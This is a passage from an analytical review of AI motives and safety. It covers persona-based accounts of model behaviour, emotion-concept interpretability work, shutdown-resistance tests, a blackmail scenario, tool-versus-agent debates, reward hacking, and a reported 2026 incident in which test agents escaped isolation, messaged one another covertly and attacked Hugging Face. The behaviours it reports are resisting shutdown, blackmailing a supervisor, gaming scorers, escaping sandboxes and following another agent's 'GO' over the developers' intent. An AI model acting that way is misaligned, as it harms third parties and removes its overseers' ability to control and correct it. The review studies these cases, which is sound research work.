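During pretraining, a language model learns to predict what comes next in documents that people wrote. A good prediction often depends on what somebody wants. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a story in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job, not knowing that he has been trying to get it himself. To continue the story plausibly, a model has to keep track of David's ambition and Linda's ignorance of it. Across billions of documents, it learns to produce many characters, or personas, with the usual human motives.

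The company then trains the model on conversations between a user and an "Assistant". According to Marks and his colleagues at Anthropic, this training mostly refines one of the many characters the model can already produce. They compare the model to an author and the Assistant to a character in the author's novel. An author can write a convincing murderer without wanting to kill anyone, so the Assistant may have a motive that the model as a whole doesn't have.

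On this account, each training example is evidence about what sort of character the Assistant is. Suppose that a model starts with a 90 per cent expectation that the Assistant is a careful programmer and a 10 per cent expectation that it is a saboteur. A careful programmer writes insecure code unasked 2 per cent of the time, and a saboteur does so 60 per cent of the time. After one example of insecure code, the probability of a saboteur is:

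(0.10 × 0.60) / (0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.02) = 77%

If the user had asked for insecure code, perhaps for a lesson on security, both characters would have written it. The example would then be no evidence of which character the Assistant is, so the probability would stay at 10 per cent.

The figures are invented, but experiments show the same pattern. Marks and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained models to write insecure code in reply to ordinary requests. The models then began to express a desire to harm people or take over the world, although nothing in the training mentioned either. The effect went away when the training requests explicitly asked for insecure code. Similarly, a model trained to use old-fashioned names for birds later said that the United States has 38 states, as if it were living in the nineteenth century. Marks and colleagues consider it somewhat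 too strong to treat all later training as this kind of updating, but few other accounts would explain why training on bird names affected the model's answer about the number of states.

Some of the human-like behaviour is deliberate. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a short summary for general readers, acknowledges that the company trains its model Claude to respond warmly, so warmth is weak evidence of an inherited character. Odder behaviour is better evidence, because no company would have rewarded it on purpose. When Claude explained why people crave sugar, it wrote of "our ancestors" and "our bodies". A Claude model running a vending business promised to deliver an order in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes expressed panic while playing Pokémon, and it seemed to play worse when it did.

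Characters can come from science fiction too. Researchers wrote the start of Claude Opus 4's private reasoning, with words that implied a secret goal, and the model continued that its goal was to make paperclips. Because the researchers had supplied the idea of a secret goal, this is poor evidence that the model had one. But it suggests that the model drew on stories about AI takeover, where paperclips are the standard example. Marks and his colleagues also cite a more direct experiment from 2026, in which more descriptions of badly behaved AI in the pretraining data made the finished assistant behave worse, and more descriptions of well-behaved AI made it behave better.

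### What the character account leaves open

If the Assistant is a character, people can predict much of its behaviour by asking what such a person would do. Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of the model's behaviour the character explains. On one extreme view, the model is a neutral simulator, and every goal belongs to a character it simulates. On the opposite view, the model has alien goals of its own and plays the Assistant only while that serves them.

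In one of their experiments, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was given a message in which a user was about to toss a coin. Heads meant that Claude would get a harmless probability problem, and tails meant that it would have to help poison a city's water supply. Claude had to continue the user's message, not reply to it, and it wrote "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent. Across many such pairs of tasks, the model favoured the result that led to the task it preferred, while the version without later training usually treated the two sides about equally. This is hard to interpret, because an author with no stake in the story would not be expected to let the Assistant's preference affect the user's lines, but such a preference is still far from a hidden plan.

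The account may also become less accurate as companies do more reinforcement learning. AlphaZero learned to win without any human text, so training can produce goal-directed behaviour that belongs to no character. Marks and his colleagues did not notice the account's predictions getting worse during 2025, when later training grew substantially, but they did not measure this.

### Emotion concepts inside a model

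Another team at Anthropic looked for traces of human-like motives inside a model. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words, such as "calm" and "desperate". They recorded the model's internal activity during the stories about each emotion and subtracted the average across all emotions, which left a characteristic pattern for each one.

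The patterns depend on meaning as well as vocabulary. When the researchers gave the model messages about taking a painkiller that differed only in the dose, the strength of the patterns changed with the number of milligrams.

They then tested whether the patterns affect what the model chooses. They asked it to choose between two activities at a time from a list of 64, and rated each activity from these choices, much as chess players are rated from their games. "Be trusted with something important to someone" scored 2,465, while helping to defraud elderly people scored 583. Artificially strengthening the "blissful" pattern while the model read about an activity raised that activity's rating by 212 points on average, and strengthening the "hostile" pattern lowered it by 303. On the usual chess scale, an activity that had been chosen half the time over another would then be chosen about 77 per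 cent of the time with the first change and 15 per cent with the second.

This is stronger evidence than a model's remarks about its feelings, because the researchers changed something inside the model and its choices changed as a result. They found that the patterns also affect how often the model flatters users, cheats on tasks and blackmails people. A motive learned from text can therefore affect a model's behavior in some of the ways that the motive affects a person's.

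Sofroniew and colleagues stress that none of this implies that the model feels anything. They also found no lasting mood. The patterns track whichever emotion matters at that point in the text, so strong "anger" may reflect a furious customer rather than the Assistant. The model can behave consistently without staying angry throughout, because it can look back at earlier parts of the conversation. Heylighen goes further and rules out feelings altogether, arguing that a language model has no living body that anything could threaten. The experiment can't test that claim, because it measures what the patterns do and not whether the model experiences anything.

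### Experiments on resistance to shutdown

In 2025, Palisade Research also tested whether thirteen leading models would accept shutdown. It gave them a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that going on to the next one would trigger a shutdown. A model counted as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. Thorstad reports that the three most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) resisted between 88 and 95 per cent of the time.

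That first version didn't ask the models to accept the shutdown. When Palisade added such a request, resistance fell to 0 per cent for GPT-5 and 2 per cent for o3, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted 67 per cent of the time when Palisade explained in the instructions that shutdown mattered even if it interrupted the task. Grok 4's rate dropped to 2 per cent when Palisade gave shutdown priority over "literally any other instruction".

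Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted*, by contrast, reports that stricter wording raised Grok 4's resistance from 93 to 97 per cent. The results probably differ because Palisade ran several versions of the test. It found that models obeyed less often when the request was in the system prompt, which holds a developer's standing instructions, than when it was in the user's message. Thorstad's figures are for requests in the user's message.

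Heylighen writes that an AI would take no steps to keep itself running. These results count against that claim, at least for systems that can act on a computer. But they would also be surprising if the models feared death, because phrasing a request more clearly doesn't usually stop people from being afraid of dying.

In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), Google DeepMind researchers put Gemini 2.5 Pro through Palisade's test and read its written reasoning to find out why it resisted shutdown. The model had treated the maths problems as its main job and was misguidedly trying to finish them. When the researchers stated clearly that accepting shutdown came first, it stopped resisting. According to Thorstad, they got the same result with three leading models when the instructions also explained how to comply. The resistance also disappeared when they told the models they were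 being shut down to be wiped and replaced by a more capable system, news that a survival instinct should have made harder to accept.

The finding has limits. A model's written reasoning may leave out what drove its behaviour. Some critics think Palisade's stricter instructions were already fairly clear. A student who has agreed to give up his pen if the invigilator asks for it would not normally hide it, even if he hadn't finished the exam. If a model has learned to obey clear instructions, those instructions might override another motive without removing it.

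Thorstad thinks the evidence gives little support to fears of catastrophe. Palisade used a single task in which resistance harmed nobody, and once the models were plainly asked to accept shutdown, most of the resistance came from one model out of thirteen. He is right about catastrophe, but a system that accepts shutdown only when the instructions are worded the right way is still a poor choice to run a factory.

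### Telling the explanations apart

A model might resist shutdown because it is imitating stories in which machines do so. Like the coffee robot, it might have a goal from its training that shutdown would frustrate. Or it might treat the user's task as more important than the user's remarks about shutdown. In both of the last two cases, the model resists in order to finish something, but a user can cancel a task they assigned just by saying so, which wouldn't work on a goal from training.

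Each explanation predicts something different when researchers change the test:

| Change to the test | Imitation of stories | Goal from training | User's task taken as primary |
|---|---|---|---|
| State clearly that shutdown comes first | May continue | Continues, unless obedience outweighs the goal | Stops |
| Let the model finish the task first | May continue | Continues if the goal is still unmet | Stops |
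| Make shutdown help with the goal or task | May continue | Stops | Stops |
| Replace a dramatic scene with a dull one | Falls | Little change | Little change |
| Train without stories of rebellious machines | Falls | Little change | Little change |

A model with a true survival instinct would resist shutdown even after it had finished its task, and even when shutdown served all its other goals. It would resist in dull scenarios as well as dramatic ones.

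Google DeepMind made the change in the first row, and the result favours the explanation that the models treated the maths problems as the priority. The models could still have reasoned like the coffee robot, since they had to keep running to finish the problems. A better test for a goal learned in training would be to train a model to pursue some result, leave that result out of the instructions, and then announce a shutdown that would prevent it. If the model still resisted when given clear instructions, a misunderstanding of the user's priorities couldn't explain the resistance.

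Imitation is a more plausible explanation for the result of another experiment, which drew attention when Anthropic released Claude 4 in 2025. As Thorstad describes it, researchers gave the model access to fictional emails revealing that a supervisor planned to shut it down at five o'clock and was having an affair. Claude threatened to expose the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. The scenario resembles the plot of a thriller, with a secret, a deadline and only one way out, so a model trained on thousands of thrillers might well continue it with blackmail. Researchers could test this by placing the same facts among hundreds of dull emails, or by comparing models trained with and without such stories.

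If imitation turns out to be the cause, the behaviour would be easier to explain but no less harmful. An AI system imitating a blackmailer with access to a real email account would still send the threat to a real supervisor, whether or not fear motivated it.

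## Whether powerful systems can remain tools

Restricting what an AI system has access to limits the harm it can do. Without access to email, for example, it can't blackmail anyone by email. Several researchers have proposed building very capable systems that answer questions or finish small jobs but never decide for themselves what to do next. If this works, people could get much of the benefit of superintelligence without first getting a machine's goals right.

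### Advice without action

Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell made the best-known case for "tool AI" in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* (2012). His main example was Google Maps, which plans routes far better than he could. It scores possible routes by distance and traffic, then displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings and get another. The software has no incentive to trick her into taking the motorway, because it doesn't maximise anything that depends on her choice.

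Karnofsky described a tool and an agent as programs that both start by calculating which action would most increase some quantity, given a fixed set of data. The tool then displays that action, along with its likely results and the alternatives, while the agent carries it out. Suppose a hospital wants shorter waiting lists, and the program calculates that closing the booking office would shorten them most, since patients who can't book don't count as waiting. A manager would reject this suggestion from a tool, but an agent would go ahead and close the office.

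Programmers can usually write the two steps separately, so Karnofsky thought they could give even a very intelligent system the tool's second step. He expected general AI to work this way by default, as most software did. He also distinguished his tool from an AI "trapped in a box", which has goals of its own and answers questions only because people have confined it.

Some critics told him that a self-improving AI would have to be an agent. He replied that a tool could go through a fixed number of rounds of improvement and then stop, leaving a better tool. Others said that it would need to act in order to gather data. He answered that it could work with the data it had and report what else would help. He had less to say to those who thought people would build agents anyway to get ahead of their rivals. He suggested security measures to prevent this, thereby accepting that tools might need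 protection from competition.

Yudkowsky replied that "show the user the best plan" leaves out most of the difficulty. Because brute-force search fails on hard problems, the program needs a way to decide which plans to consider, and people may not understand the one it picks. A chess computer's full reason for moving a pawn is a search through billions of positions. If an AI recommends a DNA sequence to cure cancer, a doctor can't tell by reading it whether it will work.

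He also thought that a tool could cause harm through its answers, depending on how its designers score them. For example, a tool scored on whether its forecasts come true could score well by predicting that a bank will fail, because frightened customers would then withdraw their money and cause the failure. Karnofsky is right that Google Maps has no reason to deceive anyone, but that is because its score depends on the route and not on the driver's reaction. A chatbot trained on its users' approval lacks this protection because its score depends on how they react.

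*Tools want to become agents* adds that a tool searching for the best plan will identify itself as an especially useful resource for its owner. The best plan may therefore be to put the tool in charge, and it would recommend this without any ambition. The owner can still refuse, but may not want to if the advice has always been good.

### Many bounded services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Eric Drexler (2019) proposed a different way to do without a central agent. He thought people pictured superintelligence as a single mind because theorists had started from an idealised human decision-maker. He started instead from the research and development that produces AI systems and the tasks they perform, and called the result Comprehensive AI Services.

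Olivia Lee (2021), in *Implications of the Comprehensive AI Services Framework on AI Safety Research*, describes an AI service as a system that delivers bounded results for a specific task, using bounded resources in bounded time. For example, a translation service receives a contract in Portuguese, returns it in English, and then stops. It may be far better than any human translator, but it has no further goal that more computers or a longer running time would help it achieve.

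Research and development also consists of tasks, so services can do it too. In his slides for *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, Drexler argues that automating those tasks leads to recursive improvement of the technology. If a company wants a system that reads X-rays, one service might prepare the images, a second propose designs, a third train the models and a fourth look for errors. A better design service produces better systems of every kind, including the next design service. Each service stops when it has delivered its work, and people decide what to order next.

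Drexler's system is general because it can produce a new service for any task, even if no single service can do everything. In his talk *Reframing superintelligence* (2018), he said agents would be useful products of such a system but not central to it. A shipping firm could order an agent to manage its port, and the research that produced the agent would carry on whether or not the agent worked.

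The weak point is coordinating the services. In a project that lasts a year, someone or something has to notice that the third step has failed and the first needs doing again. People can do this, but they slow the project down, and a service that does it is goal-directed for as long as the project lasts. Some customers also want work with no natural end, such as an investor who wants a machine to keep making money in whatever legal ways it can find.

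### Explanation without advice

Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" in 2025. One part produces theories to explain what people have observed, and the other uses those theories to answer questions. Bengio contrasts this with training a system to imitate or please people. A language model trained on boastful letters learns to write them, whereas a Scientist AI should work out why somebody would write one.

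The system gives its answers as probabilities and takes account of all the theories that fit the evidence, not just the most likely one. For example, an engineer asks whether opening a valve will damage a factory. One theory of how the pipes connect has a probability of 90 per cent and implies a 0.1 per cent chance of damage. The other has a probability of 10 per cent and implies a 40 per cent chance. The overall chance is:

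0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 4.1%

An engineer who trusted the likelier theory would open the valve, while one who saw the combined figure would check the pipes first.

Bengio also wants to use the Scientist AI to guard agents. An agent would submit each planned action to the guard, which would estimate the chance of serious harm and block the action if that chance was above a limit set by people. If the limit in the factory were 1 per cent, the valve would stay shut. The guard doesn't need goals of its own, but a company that uses one still has an agent. The guard must also understand the agent's plans well enough to predict where they lead, which gets harder as agents improve.

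| System | What goes in | What comes out | Who decides the next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky's tool AI | A question and a fixed set of data | The best option, its likely results and alternatives | The person who asked |
| Drexler's services | A bounded task with limited time and resources | A finished piece of work | The people who order the work |
| Bengio's Scientist AI | Observations and a question | Probabilities based on competing explanations | The person who asked, or a rule that people set |
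| An agent | A goal | Actions | The agent |

### Why agents have an advantage

Gwern argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that tools would lose to agents, partly because agents are worth more to buyers. A traveller would rather be driven to her destination than given good directions. People also slow tools down, so a trading program that waits for a human supervisor will lose to one that doesn't.

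Human supervisors can also make results worse. In Advanced Chess, which Knapp had used as an example of people and machines working together, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. Later, players mainly picked from the computer's suggestions. By about 2007, according to Gwern, games were increasingly decided by human mistakes, some as simple as clicking on the wrong square.

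Gwern's second argument is that agents also learn better, because they can choose which data to collect and how to use their computation. For example, a laboratory might want to find, to the nearest degree, the temperature between 0 and 1,000 degrees at which an alloy fails. A system that picks each test can start at 500 and halve the remaining range every time, so it needs ten tests, while a system that learns from a fixed set of evenly spaced tests needs about a thousand.

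Gwern adds a short proof that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool. An agent can choose only to answer questions, so it can match the tool where acting is no help and beat it where acting is useful. He notes that this assumes the agent has enough data to learn when to stop acting. The proof also concerns only performance, so someone worried about what an agent might do would still prefer a tool.

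The argument about learning depends on a very broad idea of action. Gwern counts it as a kind of agency when a network chooses which part of an image to concentrate on or which examples to train on. These choices do make systems more capable, but a program that examines a blurred number plate more closely has no reason to prevent anyone from switching it off. A tool can make thousands of such choices while working out an answer and still leave every action in the outside world to a person. The commercial argument is therefore the stronger reason to expect the kind of agents Karnofsky wanted to avoid.

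In *Should Machines Be Tools or Tool-Users?* (2018), Dan Bruiger also doubts that a tool can have the capabilities people want without being fully autonomous and so beyond their control. But, like Heylighen, he takes living organisms as his model. A program that books flights without supervision is autonomous in a much weaker sense, and companies can sell such programs without building anything like an organism.

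### What developers built

The chatbots of early 2023 were close to Karnofsky's idea of a tool, because they answered a prompt and then waited for the next one. They had also learned most of what they knew from pretraining, without choosing their own data or acting in the world. Gwern's argument about learning gives little reason to expect this method to work so well, although he had acknowledged that reinforcement learning is a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch.

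Developers then used reinforcement learning to make such models better at finishing tasks, as OpenAI did with o1 in 2024. By 2026, companies were training models to use software, run their own programs and keep going for hours, and the time horizons METR measured had grown accordingly. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, gives the obvious commercial explanation that users want agents, as Gwern had correctly argued.

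Drexler was also partly right. Genewein and colleagues mention AI runs that translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language in less than two weeks. This is the kind of job Drexler had in mind, with a clear result and an end, but agents can do it by working through unforeseen problems. Genewein and colleagues also expect much of today's skilled mental work to become a commodity sold by interchangeable suppliers, and they list large groups of cooperating agents as one possible route to superintelligence. But Drexler imagined many separate systems for separate tasks, whereas companies now sell one general model for translation, programming and medical questions.

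The same model can now often serve as either of Karnofsky's two programs. A lawyer can ask it to suggest changes to a contract, or give it access to her email and tell it to settle the terms with the other side. But training for the second use may change the model's behavior in general, because both uses share the same parameters. *Aren't AIs just tools?* even claims that AI systems tend to become more driven as developers train them to be more effective.

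### Learning to pursue the score

The score a model earns in reinforcement learning rarely measures exactly what the developer wants. Suppose a developer asks a model for a program that identifies leap years, and automatically tests the program on 1900, 2000 and 2023. The model can pass by writing a program that applies the leap-year rule, or it can cheat by listing the three expected answers. Training strengthens both approaches, although the list is useless for 2024.

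Training increases cheating most on hard tasks. Suppose a model cheats in 5 per cent of its attempts, cheating always passes, and each round of training makes an approach more common in proportion to how often it passes. After five rounds, cheating rises to only about 6 per cent of attempts if honest work passes 95 per cent of the time, but to 84 per cent if honest work passes 40 per cent of the time. On an impossible task, honest work never passes, so training can strengthen only cheating.

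A list of leap years won't help a model with its next task, but working out how tasks are scored and satisfying those criteria will help with nearly all of them. A model that trains on many thousands of tasks could learn this as a general skill. It would then be goal-directed, aiming for high scores although nobody had meant to give it that goal.

Some cheating is only a habit. A model that has learned to copy expected answers might keep copying them even after being told that an examiner will read the code, whereas a model that pursues the score would change its method to suit how it believed the code would now be marked.

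OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a more elaborate case from training. An agent had to recreate a software package. It found an unknown flaw in the testing interface, used it to reach the original package, copied that into its answer and received a high reward. In its written reasoning, the agent briefly questioned whether this was allowed, then continued, "We just need solve. Fine." OpenAI found that attempts to find hidden files or inspect the evaluation code became more common during one training run, and that the training had then reinforced them. That run contributed to the model mainly responsible for the attack on Hugging Face.

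### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. Each task gives an agent a program with a known flaw, which the agent has to use to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. To see what the models could do, OpenAI had left out many of the safeguards it uses for customers. It intended the agents to work separately and without internet access, but some of them found a way to leave one another messages, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

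METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), conducted with a researcher from Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents used the unauthorised message board, posting more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 of these agents took part in the attack. About 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released to the public.

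Many of the agents had tasks that couldn't be done. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its programs can't be broken into through the intended flaw. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the board, so a task from that group was about 47 times as likely to come up there as one the models had solved.

Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the flags without doing the tasks. They could have passed by submitting those flags. But some had read the paper about ExploitGym and concluded that a scorer would also check their records to see whether they had used the intended flaw. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the days the agents spent trying to fool one did not improve their scores.

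METR judged that the agents seemed to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to understand how the scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. The agents hoped to find records of other ExploitGym runs there. OpenAI puts more weight on the search for solutions, but it also describes agents that kept attacking Hugging Face days after they had found the right flag, because of what they thought the scorer would check. In both accounts the agents were pursuing a passing score. They also changed their methods to suit what they believed about the scoring, which a mere habit of copying answers wouldn't explain.

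METR read the agents' private reasoning and found that they had recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. Of 533 agents that had already been on the board for at least four hours, more than 90 per cent joined the attack anyway. Before METR's analysis, Fortune (2026) had reported in July that the agents might not have considered their work cheating, and had quoted a Hugging Face employee who said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

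METR's judgement about motive is tentative. Its investigators had over a thousand very long records, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of them, although some of the attackers ran on the same model. They found that GPT-5.6 Sol tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them.

### What the agents wanted

The attack is strong evidence that current systems can pursue an outcome persistently, working around many obstacles and against their developer's intentions. OpenAI found that some agents stopped reasoning about their own tasks and began to collect access, credentials and information that might be useful to the group. Bostrom's theory predicts this kind of instrumental goal, and the final goal here seems to have been merely to pass a test.

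The agents showed little sign of a survival instinct. Some volunteered for experiments that could ruin their own runs, because the results might help the others. Some recruited volunteers, looking for agents with little of their budget left and arguing that an agent the scorer was going to disqualify anyway had nothing to lose. An agent that feared its own end would be unlikely to volunteer, but one that cared only about passing tests might do so once it could no longer pass.

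But an agent that cared only about its own score would have no reason to help the others after that. METR found that the agents were generally inclined to help their "peers", and their reasoning contained outbursts such as "OH MY GOD!" when they discovered the board. This looks like human loyalty and excitement, and the models could have learned both from text. OpenAI has a simpler explanation for the cooperation. It had trained models to work in teams on some tasks, and it believes they carried this behaviour over to tasks they were supposed to do alone.

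Some agents may also have been following orders from the wrong source. One paused after writing in its reasoning that it shouldn't do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation and went ahead. A few agents refused to take part. A trained pursuit of scores, a trained readiness to cooperate and poor judgement about whose instructions count can explain the group's behaviour, so there is no need to assume hatred of people, ambition or fear.

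The attack also exposes a risk in Drexler's proposal, because limits on each service are not enough if the services can find one another. Each agent had a narrow task, a limited budget and its own isolated computer, so each resembled a bounded service. But the agents formed a group that divided up the work, with one agent sending out roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Nobody had designed this group or given it a task. The agents duplicated work and got in one another's way, so the group was far from a unified mind, but it achieved things that METR thinks no single agent of similar ability could have.

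### Whether the test was to blame

One reading is that the attack came mainly from how the test was designed and configured. OpenAI gave agents impossible tasks, told them to break into software, let some of them run for days and offered no good way to give up. It left off monitoring that it later estimated would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. Most of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI launched never used the board.

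The best evidence for this reading is a later OpenAI experiment that measured how often a model compromised infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model had the standing instructions and surrounding software of the public ChatGPT product. If capability alone made systems attack whatever stood in their way, changing the instructions and software shouldn't have made such a difference.

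If this reading is right, the attack is weak evidence of what a capable system will do by nature, and developers can prevent most such behaviour by fairly ordinary means. They can remove broken tasks, isolate the agents properly, watch their reasoning and let them stop. The results would also be a poor guide to how the same model behaves when it helps a customer with a spreadsheet.

Safety would then depend on everyone who runs a capable model setting it up well every time. Ordinary work also includes impossible tasks, such as reconciling accounts when half the receipts are missing. And even a hundredfold reduction can leave many incidents. If an unprotected agent attacked other systems in 5 per cent of hard tasks, a protected one would still do so in 500 out of every million.

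The configuration also can't explain where the behaviour came from. OpenAI traced the first message board to a training run in May, two months before the attack, and found that unauthorised communication and probing of the test environment increased during training. The July test gave the agents a reason and an opportunity to use what they had learned. METR's investigation didn't cover training. *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, published by The Decoder, reported that METR had earlier called for independent researchers to examine whether such behaviour can be traced to particular reinforcement learning runs. A direct test would give the same solvable and impossible tasks to versions of the model from before and after the training. If only the later version attacked other systems, and only on the impossible tasks, both the training and the test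 would be responsible.

OpenAI is treating both as causes. It is tightening security and training models to recognise a broken task and ask for help or stop. How well this training works depends on the rewards. If a correct report that a task is impossible earns half a mark, and a cheat earns a full mark unless the developer catches it, stopping earns more on average only when the developer catches more than half of the cheats. A larger reward for stopping would help, but it would also encourage models to declare hard tasks impossible, and the developer often doesn't know which tasks are impossible.

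A tool in Karnofsky's sense could have found the same plan, but it would have listed "break into another company" as an option and waited for somebody at OpenAI to reject it. That would have prevented the attack, as long as somebody read the list. But many of the agents' records ran to millions of tokens. A person reading at an ordinary speed would need about 250 hours to read five million tokens, and METR had around 1,300 records.

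## How the answers change descriptions of takeoff

The attack on Hugging Face was a problem of both speed and goals, because the agents worked faster than people could follow and nobody had asked for the attack. Most descriptions of takeoff make assumptions about both, and a grid helps show where the descriptions disagree.

Growth is abrupt here if AI goes far beyond human level before weaker systems have changed the world much or given people much warning. It is gradual if weaker systems transform the economy first. A system has goals of its own if it pursues something that the people in charge of it didn't choose. An AI that takes over a television station on a general's orders is goal-directed, but it is pursuing the general's goal.

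| | Systems with goals of their own | Systems that pursue other people's goals |
|---|---|---|
| Abrupt growth | An AI takes control within days or months | The owner of an AI takes control within days or months |
| Gradual growth | Many AI systems slip out of control over years | AI spreads through the economy over decades, like electricity |

### Two ways to time a takeoff

Whether a takeoff looks abrupt depends on what people measure. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) compares two definitions. (Language models drafted most of this review for the research organisation RAND, and the researchers directed and checked it.) Bostrom times the climb from human-level AI to superintelligence, calling it fast if it takes minutes to days, moderate if it takes months to years, and slow if it takes decades or centuries. Christiano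 defines a slow takeoff as one in which world economic output doubles over four years before it first doubles within one year.

"Slow" is a strange word for a takeoff in which output doubles in four years. That is growth of 19 per cent a year, about six times the world economy's current rate of roughly 3 per cent. At the current rate, doubling takes 23 years.

The same events can also count as different speeds of takeoff under different definitions. Suppose a company's AI goes from human level to superintelligence in six months, but the company keeps it secret and the economy does not change. Bostrom would call that a moderate takeoff. By Christiano's definition, no takeoff has happened yet, and if the company then released the AI and economic output doubled within a year, the takeoff would be fast. Sarma and colleagues note that some people worry most about rapid progress inside laboratories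 combined with slow adoption outside, because outsiders would see little of the progress.

Some forecasters expect a decade or more between AI that can fully automate research and superintelligence, because they think limits on hardware, data or new ideas will slow progress. That would be a slow takeoff by Bostrom's measure, though the automated research could still change the economy quickly.

Neither definition mentions goals. Sarma and colleagues define AGI by the work it can do and deliberately leave out whether it pursues goals autonomously. A forecast that AGI will arrive in 2032 and superintelligence two years later therefore does not indicate which column of the grid to prepare for.

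### Abrupt growth

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) belongs in the top left. He thought a takeoff, if one came, would probably be explosive, because each improvement would help the AI make the next. The first project to reach superintelligence might gain a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough to dominate the world. His argument that the AI's goals could be dangerous rests on his earlier claims that a very intelligent system could want almost anything and would probably find power useful for getting it.

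Bostrom adds that such an AI might behave well while it is weak and stop behaving well once it is strong enough to win. The change would seem abrupt to people watching, even if the AI's capability had been rising steadily for years.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and Soares, fits the same cell, although its argument relies more on goals than on speed. They argue that companies grow AI systems through training instead of designing them piece by piece, so the systems end up wanting things that nobody chose. They emphasise a break in the stakes, which could occur even if capability rose perfectly smoothly. Engineers can learn from their failures only while AI is too weak to kill everyone, so methods developed on weaker systems have to work the first time on one strong enough to do so.

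If the systems obey, the danger comes from their owner. Suppose a company has AI systems that do a decade of research in a year and follow every instruction from its chief executive. It could soon have better cyberweapons and intelligence than most governments. According to Semafor's summary of *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), an essay by Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, he warns both that an AI might seize power itself and that autocratic states might use AI for repression. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that he also sees potential for abuse within democracies and wants accountability and guardrails "for everyone".

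Making AI obedient doesn't stop people from using it to seize power, and may make it easier for them. People who seize power have always needed soldiers, clerks and engineers, some of whom refuse to take part. An army of machines that always obeys would remove that obstacle.

### Gradual growth

Christiano's essay *Takeoff Speeds* (2018) argues that before anyone builds an extremely capable AI, somebody will build a slightly worse one that is already very valuable. This puts his slow takeoff in the bottom row but doesn't determine the column. His later essay *What failure looks like* (2019) addresses the systems' goals. It suggests that training may favour systems that seek influence, because doing so often helps them perform well. Such systems could spread through companies and governments while behaving usefully, until some crisis shows that nobody can remove them.

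The same essay describes a failure without any such ambition, in which machines keep getting better at whatever people can measure. A police force might use AI to reduce the number of reported crimes, and the AI might do it by discouraging people from reporting them. Christiano therefore only partly fits the bottom left.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet. They expect it to change the world a great deal, but over decades, because organisations learn to use new technology slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They treat AI as a tool that people can keep under control, and expect supervising it to become a growing share of human work. Their view belongs in the bottom right cell, along with Munkittrick's gradual joining of minds and machines. Drexler's bounded services could go in either cell on the right,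 depending on how fast automated research proves to be.

Evidence on adoption partly supports Narayanan and Kapoor. According to Sarma and colleagues, research in Denmark found hardly any effect of AI on the labour market up to early 2024. In a METR trial, experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer with the AI tools of early 2025, although they thought the tools had made them 20 per cent faster. But ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, and the tools in the METR trial were far weaker than today's. The results are stronger evidence that people misjudge how much AI helps them than that AI will keep helping so little.

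A deeper objection is that adoption was slow in the past because people had to do the adopting. A hospital may need ten years to reorganise around a new computer system because its staff have to redesign the work and train one another. A sufficiently capable AI could do much of that itself. It couldn't hurry a regulator or build a factory overnight, so how much it sped up adoption would vary a great deal between industries.

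### Fast growth without a break

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three others published in April 2025, doesn't fit neatly into either row. A fictional company called OpenBrain uses AI to speed up its own research. In early 2026, its algorithms improve 50 per cent faster than they would have without AI, and by the autumn of 2027 they improve about fifty times as fast. This leaves people hardly any time to study each system, but each one comes from a slightly weaker system that they could have studied, so growth continues without a sudden break. Sarma and colleagues therefore point out that even this scenario may be consistent with a gradual takeoff.

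The scenario also has two endings, which fall in different columns. In one, OpenBrain races ahead with an AI that has its own goals, and the AI's successors eventually kill nearly everyone. In the other, the company slows down and builds an AI that obeys, which leaves a small committee with enormous power. Takeoff runs at much the same speed in both until the company makes its choice.

The economist Li Gan gives this kind of growth a mathematical form. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, borrows a later estimate from Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project. At full speed, the group expects 18 months between an AI that fully automates software engineering and one that beats the best human experts at nearly every kind of mental work. Gan sets capability, F, at 0 for the first system and 1 for the second, and assumes:

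dF/dt = φ(F) × (xK)^ε

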